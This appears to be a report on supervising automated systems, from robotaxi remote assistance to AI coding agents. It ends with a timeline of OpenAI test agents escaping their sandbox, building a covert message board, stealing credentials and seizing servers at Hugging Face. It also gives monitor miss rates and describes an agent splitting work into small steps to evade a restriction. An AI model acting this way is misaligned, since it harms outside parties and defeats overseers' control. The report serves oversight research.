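A burst like this once a month would add only 60 alerts to the usual 14,400, so a staffing plan based on the monthly average would not account for it. Even ten supervisors would need 45 minutes to clear the backlog, and on an ordinary day they would be idle 80% of the time.

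Recognising that the 60 alerts have one cause and answering them together takes less work than handling each one separately. The company also needs a fallback that is safe for as long as the backlog might last. An agent that can safely hold for ten minutes may cause problems if it holds for three hours.

### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo runs robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although some vehicles will be parked or charging. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 for each hour an agent is on duty.

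When a car sends a request for help, such as how to get around an obstacle, an agent from a shared pool replies with advice that the car can reject. These agents don't watch the traffic. By the fan-out formula, one agent can serve 43 cars if each car runs on its own for 42 times as long as a request takes. If a request took 30 seconds, each car would have to run on its own for 21 minutes between requests.

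Outsiders can't check how often the cars need human help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo wrote in a letter to Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that agents take seconds on average to answer the rest. Even with that average, some waits could be very long on a bad day.

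Quick answers can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. For that decision the agent is in the loop, since the car waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) described what happened in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

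| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark; the cars cope without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation climb well above normal and agents take longer to answer |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, workers retrieved it. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

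Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests. The company had set up the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days. The checks had worked in smaller outages, but with a larger fleet they sent the agents too many questions at once.

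SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports in its account of a March 2026 hearing that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo was also slow to answer the city's emergency staff, taking almost an hour in one case. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figures show about that many stops among 829 cars, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

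Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the road could mean freeing particular cars first. Remote staff who handle each car separately, in the order requests arrive, may free the car at the back while the one in front still can't move.

Waymo had five hours between the first traffic light failures and the surge in requests. It has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. One decision can replace hundreds, but a mistake in it would affect hundreds of cars. For example, a car that crosses intersections more readily may encounter a police officer directing traffic by hand, as officers did that evening.

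A better fallback would also have reduced the harm. A vehicle can reasonably stand still for a few seconds while it waits for an answer, but not for several minutes in a junction. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and puts fewer robotaxis into service if necessary. This makes customers wait for a ride, but keeps the number of robotaxis within what the staff can handle.

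### A fixed ratio or enough staff for the worst day

After the power cut, California legislators considered a minimum staffing ratio. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the proposal changed from one remote worker for every three vehicles to one for every five. With all 3,000 Waymo vehicles on the road, the first ratio would require 1,000 people on duty and the second 600, instead of 70.

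A required ratio of supervisors to vehicles is easy to inspect, but it ignores how often the vehicles need help. It could force a company with very capable cars to pay hundreds of people to wait, yet still provide too few supervisors for cars that constantly need help.

The final law has a different rule, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). From July 2028, companies must have enough staff to respond immediately to every request, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once. Each company estimates that number from its own hazard analysis, so the capacity requirement depends on the worst case the company considers. The staffing requirement has an exception for wider failures of the phone network, which may well accompany a large power cut.

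Waymo has continued to expand. In May 2026, California's regulator asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams and procedures. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power cut. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) set the objection aside as outside the scope of the review and approved the expansion in August.

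### Does attention fade?

Some supervisors have to watch continuously. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals on long watches. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a blank clock face one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and that their performance changed little after that. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance.

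Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reviewed later experiments in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) and concluded that watching for rare signals tires people because it takes sustained effort, even though it looks easy.

The vigilance decrement doesn't always appear in real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2024) examined how 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women. As a session went on, the readers worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found didn't change significantly.

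Mammogram readers have to make a decision about every woman and can work at their own pace. A supervisor watching a quiet screen may go hours without deciding anything, which is closer to the task in Mackworth's clock test. An organisation might therefore do better to give supervisors a steady series of cases to judge than a live feed to watch. If someone must watch a feed, swapping people about every half hour is a sensible precaution.

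A second task can relieve boredom, but its effect depends on how the supervisor finds out about trouble. Supervisors can probably answer emails while waiting for a loud alarm that gives them minutes to respond, but they can't if they have to spot the trouble by eye, as the Tempe crash showed. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor, and Aurora restricts them.

### Nights, weekends and long shifts

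A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. A four-seat desk needs around 20 people. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. That averages 42 hours a week, so four people can keep one seat filled only if nobody is absent.

Waymo's letter gives 5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am as examples of nine-hour shifts. These overlap by an hour, which leaves time for a handover. Shorter shifts mean less fatigue but more handovers, and operators can lose track of an open alert during each one. A company can check whether its shifts are too long by comparing response times in the first and last hours.

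Cutting the desk from four supervisors to one at night reduces its capacity by much more than three quarters. Four supervisors can handle 20 alerts an hour with a 9% chance that an alert waits more than two minutes. One supervisor can meet the same standard only at about 1.2 alerts an hour, because nobody else can pick up an alert that arrives while that person is busy. The company would have to run far fewer agents at night and at weekends, or make more of them hold until morning.

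### Authority to stop without penalty

A supervisor who expects to get in trouble for stopping a healthy system may wait for certainty and use up the time available to intervene. Supervisors therefore need both the authority to stop the system and a promise that a reasonable false stop won't count against them.

Aurora forbids retaliation against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time and automatically passes their tasks to others. It also measures agents on correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends their certification after a mistake until they retrain. This keeps someone who has misunderstood a task from repeating the error. But if a company treated an unnecessary stop made out of caution as a mistake, its staff would soon learn to hesitate to stop.

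Letting supervisors rest also requires spare staff. If one of four supervisors logs out, the chance of a long wait rises from 9% to 32%. Supervisors can see that their colleagues will struggle without them, so they may stay at the desk even when they are too tired to work well.

### Losing the skill to step in

Bainbridge had warned that unused skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in four Polish endoscopy centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

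The AI company TinyFish cites the drop as a sign that people who supervise AI may be losing the skills they would need to intervene. That is plausible, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods. With 1,443 patients, the estimate is imprecise, and the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Three months is too short to show whether the loss would continue or whether a few weeks of unaided work would reverse it.

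The safest response is to have supervisors regularly do some of the work by hand. For rare emergencies, training may be the only practice they get. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, and as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Waymo recertifies its remote agents every six months, but passing in a quiet week doesn't show how an agent would cope with a full queue. Its drills would also need to include surges.

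## Supervising AI agents: approval prompts, automatic monitors and delay

A storage tank or a robotaxi fails in fairly few ways, and engineers can write an alarm for most of them. Alarms are much harder to write for an AI agent, which may take many different actions a minute on a task that nobody has done in that way before. The record of its work can also be too long to check as it happens. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a team of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

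Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem. The time available to intervene is the gap between the copying and the sending, which might be a few seconds.

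### Three points at which to check

| Arrangement | When the check happens | Effect on the time margin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | A person decides before each action | The action waits, so there is no deadline | People approve harmful actions |
| Blocking monitor | A program decides before each action | The action waits, usually briefly | The monitor misses some harmful actions and blocks some harmless ones |
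| After-the-fact monitor | A program reviews the session once it is over | Positive only if the harm develops slowly | Fast harms are already irreversible |

Approval prompts and blocking monitors are designed to stop harmful actions before they run, so their value depends on how many they catch. An after-the-fact monitor reviews actions only after they have run, but it can use more evidence, including how the session ended.

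### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

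A high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve commands without reading them closely, because most commands are safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they seem to read some requests more closely than others. But they may also reject a plan because they want something different.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

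The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with its own product. Still, real developers would have to catch dangerous commands almost four times as often as these testers to stop half of the commands.

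Many users stop approving individual actions. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same Anthropic study, puts the share at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to be moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop), but the figures don't show whether they interrupt the harmful actions.

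Switching off approval prompts can let agents damage files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of such damage and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

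### Prompts that show the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts would help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, with one of four kinds of prompt. The fullest version, a consequence summary, described the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice data.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
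|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts as a consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance. More information also took longer to read, so 100 decisions would take about 55 minutes with the summary and 27 with the short description.

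Even with the short description, participants rejected 45% of harmful requests, a much better result than with the prompts in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were different, but one likely reason is that half of the requests were harmful, so participants had good cause to be suspicious. In ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare, people would probably catch fewer of them with the summary too.

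Another approach is to ask people for approval less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these, and people who saw only the actions that an AI model passed on blocked 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 40%.

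The rules themselves did little harm. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", and when the assistant later asked them, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which everyone who was asked allowed. But about half also let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

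An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, lists this as a way to reduce fatigue. A single decision replaces many small ones, and people seem to take it more seriously, but the agent may revise the approved plan when it runs into an error.

### Catching errors in an agent's work

People who check an agent's work may feel more careful than they are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

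In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check, but in only 35 did they find evidence that could have exposed the defect. For instance, one program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show that, so participants needed to try a charge followed by an equal refund.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

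Better displays may help people work faster without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work with 12 people. Participants found errors sooner, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People also seem to rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them, according to research cited by Hossain and colleagues. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied this question with 303 participants.

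### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's warning about fading skills to people who supervise AI agents. Agents also produce more than anyone can read, so supervisors learn to skim and approve, and after months of this they are less able to notice a failure.

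Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, and companies treat approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would lead people to check even less.

The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research into automation, studies of people using chatbots, and reports from developers who find it hard to stay engaged. They also cite work showing that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. This evidence supports the claim that people supervise agents poorly more strongly than the claim that supervising agents makes them worse. Mitchell and colleagues present the training problem as a possibility.

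The newer studies are inconclusive. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within sessions, so a break might reverse it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience of agents were no better or worse at fixing hidden defects, but a study of 36 people could easily miss a difference. A proper test would require following the same supervisors for months.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give the mental needs of supervisors as much weight as the abilities of agents. Besides rotation and regular practice without AI, they suggest that supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's and review related actions together. Organisations could also plant known errors to see whether supervisors catch them. These are sensible precautions even if the decline turns out to be small, though they take time away from other work.

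One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit project files without a check, because the user can review the edits later. A classifier, which is a separate AI model, checks most other actions, such as running commands, and can block them before they happen.

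The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything that looks risky, and a slower check then takes a second look at what the filter flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic's engineers reported these error rates for an early version:

| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
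|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Actions beyond the user's permission missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes almost all of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

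In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding a routine prompt to the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

The classifier can do much worse when instructions are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that deliberately used ambiguous requests, such as to clean up files without saying clearly which ones. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Some of those actions never reached the classifier, which missed 70% of the ones that did. The test was harder than ordinary use, so 81% is not a typical miss rate, but the result suggests that auto mode depends heavily on users saying clearly what they allow.

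When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. If it is running where nobody can answer, the session ends. This keeps interruptions rare. Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that a similar system interrupts users in about 7% of chats.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If an agent kept trying equally harmful actions, each with an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, one would succeed before the third block about 43% of the time. In practice, the classifier would probably give similar attempts the same result, and most retries are meant to be safer.

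Hossain and colleagues designed a monitor for harm that builds up over several steps. When an agent creates a file, the monitor records every source that went into it, so a report.csv made from raw invoice data would still count as raw invoice data. The monitor can then block an action that breaks the user's instructions, or one whose history is incomplete. In tests with one agent, the monitor cut the share of harmful outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0%.

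### Reversible and irreversible actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. At auto mode's reported error rates, the classifier would block eight of the harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed each action instead and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, about nine harmful actions would go ahead. The reviews would take about 45 hours at 16 seconds each.

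At these rates, a blocking monitor followed by a review is the better choice for actions that people can undo. The review can find the two harmful actions that got through, and someone can reverse them. If an action is quick and easy to undo, as with an edit to a saved file, it may not need a check beforehand.

For irreversible actions, the monitor is still better than routine prompts, but letting two in ten through may be unacceptable. The company can block such actions, make them reversible, or require consent from someone with the time and information to judge them. The monitor should run first, and requests for consent should be rare enough for people to read them. Anthropic blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, unless the user leaves auto mode or runs the command personally. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

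*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their decisions depended on the possible consequences and whether they could reverse them. It suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends stronger real-time monitoring when the stakes are high, the actions are irreversible, or the agent has wide freedom to choose its tools. It counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. An agent that summarises documents in a test environment would need much less monitoring than one that moves money.

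Partnership on AI bases the recommendation in its report partly on the record of other safety-critical industries, and the report does not test monitors for agents. It acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

### OpenAI's review after the session

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that an AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended. The monitor had access to the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, and passed suspicious cases to staff.

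Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them, roughly seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No real session triggered the highest severity level.

The small number of alerts isn't strong evidence that little went wrong. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others, but OpenAI couldn't confidently estimate how many it missed. Less than 0.1% of the agents' activity, mostly in unusual or local set-ups, was outside its coverage, but that could still mean up to 10,000 sessions in every ten million.

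Whether this supervision is preventive depends on how fast the harm develops. Suppose an agent does something harmful 20 minutes before its session ends, the review takes the full 30 minutes, and staff need another 30 to investigate and step in. The required time is then 80 minutes:

| Invented harm | Available time | Time margin |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uploads a confidential file to a public site | Almost none | About −80 minutes |
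| The agent starts cloud computers that will use up the budget in three hours | 180 minutes | +100 minutes |
| The agent adds a security flaw to software due for release in 15 hours | 900 minutes | +820 minutes |

The monitor can prevent the overspending and the flawed release but can only document the upload. A longer session lengthens the delay, because the 30 minutes start only when the session ends. If an agent goes wrong at the beginning of a ten-hour task, the alert may come more than ten hours later. OpenAI wanted to shorten the delay and eventually check actions before they ran, which would let the monitor block them.

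Late alerts can still prevent future incidents. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried to get around the restriction by splitting its work into small steps so that none looked suspicious. It eventually switched to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the workaround and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less common but didn't end them.

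### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology lab

Reviewers can miss a failure if they check only the result. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology lab that was testing how well agents did ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to measure how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then for the whole group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the lab's automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they audited how the agent had reached its answer.

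A well-chosen signal can reveal some failures sooner. In another task, an agent had to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher plotted both to check that the data made sense, which was much quicker than reading a full log. But if the agent mixed up two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label would be off by one frame and the plot could still look right.

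The lab usually examined the agents' work after the agents had finished, so the study shows what a supervisor might look for but not whether the supervisor could step in fast enough. It suggests that a live display should show a few signals that an expert can interpret immediately, and that the expert has to help choose those signals.

Passi and Singh also describe steering, in which people set limits and give instructions before the agent starts. This can prevent failures that would be too fast to stop later, but only if someone anticipates them. The lab debated how much to specify. In a small experiment, an agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with brief ones, but was more expensive to run. Writing out every step also takes up some of the time the scientists hoped to save by using an agent.

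## A worked case: the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test left the isolated environment OpenAI had built for them. Looking for ways to pass the test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Both companies later published detailed times, from which we can work out how long each had to step in. OpenAI's technical report lists its own alerts alongside the agents' actions, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* replays 17,613 actions that the company recovered. The break-in did several kinds of harm, each of which became irreversible at a different time. The first did so at 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first gave the agents secret information, including credentials. The table shows when the other events happened relative to that leak, with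 all times in UTC.

| Time | Event | Distance from the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI gets an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | About 2 weeks before |
| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | 5 days 9 hours before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain access to the internet | 3 days 5 hours before |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face recovered, on another company's servers | 2 days 2 hours before |
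| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 working Hugging Face credentials | 19 hours before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First leak from a Hugging Face server | – |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | 11½ hours after |
| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Agents have administrative control of several groups of servers | About a day after |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts network access | 2 days 10 hours after |
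| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 5 days after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI gets another alert | 8 days 7 hours after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the tests | 8 days 13 hours after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 9 days after |

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's times don't always match. OpenAI reports that the agents took under 13 hours to get from running commands on one server to administrative control of several groups of servers. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's account by the IT firm noze, puts the first such access at 22:43 on 11 July, six and a half hours after the first command. The time available to prevent the takeover may therefore have been half what OpenAI's figure suggests.

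### OpenAI's early warnings

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal store of software packages. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission. The team had detected the problem more than six weeks before the leak, but the news did not reach the leaders who handled the security incident in July.

On 27 June, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They found that agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not have to stop.

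The alert had reached people who could investigate it, and they correctly identified its source, but they seem to have misunderstood how serious it was. The agents had taken administrator control of the store the evening before, and the earliest date OpenAI's report gives for responders finding this is 5 July. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but scanning a network may have looked normal in a test that asks agents to hack. It may also have been unclear who had the authority to stop a run, as OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on this.

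The agents' heavy use of the store crashed it late on 4 July. By the time responders opened an incident the next day, the agents had held administrator control for almost nine days. The staff then took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within five and a half hours.

However, the leaders still did not know about the message board, which responders had found on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. The responders had fixed one weakness in the store but had not dealt with the agents' habit of looking for others.

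OpenAI's report lists no further alert until 19 July. This was a detection failure. The company already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of other agents, including its coding agents, but did not run them on these tests.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they should have. The evidence supports "should have", because on 27 June the staff already knew which test was responsible and had two weeks to prevent the break-in.

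### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face had much less time. It probably had its first chance to notice on Friday 10 July, when an agent checked that the 14 leaked credentials worked. But a login with a valid credential looks ordinary. The first leak came early on Saturday, three minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious file.

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, and it discovered the attack by connecting several of those signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to noze's summary of the later technical account, several layers of the company's defences had produced signals during the attack, but the alerts' severity stayed too low and nobody connected them in time.

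This was mainly a ranking failure. The agents took 7,677 of the recovered actions on 11 July, more than five a minute, and few would have looked decisive alone. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a description of staff having to connect thousands of weak signals while the agent kept trying new routes. A test that keeps a running total of evidence, such as CUSUM, suits this kind of problem better than a threshold for each event.

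The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert to a person or identify who received it, so it is hard to judge how well the routing worked. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". The wording suggests weekend cover was weak, although the company doesn't state this.

Faster paging might have prevented most of what followed the first leak, though not the leak itself. If Hugging Face had paged someone ten minutes after the leak, and that person had needed two hours to understand the problem and shut down the affected service, they would have finished about nine hours before the agents ran their first command. This depends on the system rating the leak as severe, since the new promise covers only high-severity signals.

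Hugging Face cut the agents' network access more than two days after the leak. By then, the agents had taken credentials, source code and private datasets containing test solutions. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Its response limited the harm but came too late to protect what the agents had already copied.

### The alert on 19 July

OpenAI's next alert came almost six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face. It concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, where agents were again gaining access they should not have had.

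The alert came at 12:03, when there was still time to prevent some of this new harm. At 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. By 15:59, they had full control of an underlying server. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI hasn't reported when someone first read the alert, so the delay could have come from routing the alert, understanding it or deciding to stop the tests.

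On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. The discovery helped Hugging Face explain an attack that had ended a week earlier.

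### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI now requires monitors that read agents' reasoning on tests like this one, and has set new rules for what happens after an alert:

- The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. This is a goal.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the test.
- If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
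- OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time.

The pause rule would have mattered most on 27 June, when staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to continue. The alert was correct, since the agents were scanning the network, and a pause would have come two weeks before the break-in. But this assumes that the alert would have counted as severe and that nobody would have dismissed it as normal behaviour in a hacking test.

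Automatic termination when nobody responds to an alert would not have helped on 27 June, because people did respond. A response cancels the termination even if the problem continues, just as acknowledging the alarm on a storage tank can stop its timer. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, which would close this gap.

For the days just before the break-in, the result depends on which sign sets off the monitor. Suppose notification and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, and both detection and the stop are immediate. The required time is then an hour:

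| First sign that triggers an alert | Available time before the first leak | Time margin |
|---|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access | 76 hours 32 minutes | About +75½ hours |
| Agents rebuild the message board | 60 hours 37 minutes | About +59½ hours |
| Agents share Hugging Face credentials | 18 hours 57 minutes | About +18 hours |
| An agent uploads the malicious file | 3 minutes | −57 minutes |

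The rules leave plenty of time if the monitor reacts to the agents' preparations, but none if it reacts only to the attack itself. They would also have helped on 19 July, when even a pause after a full hour, at 13:03, would have come 1 hour 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

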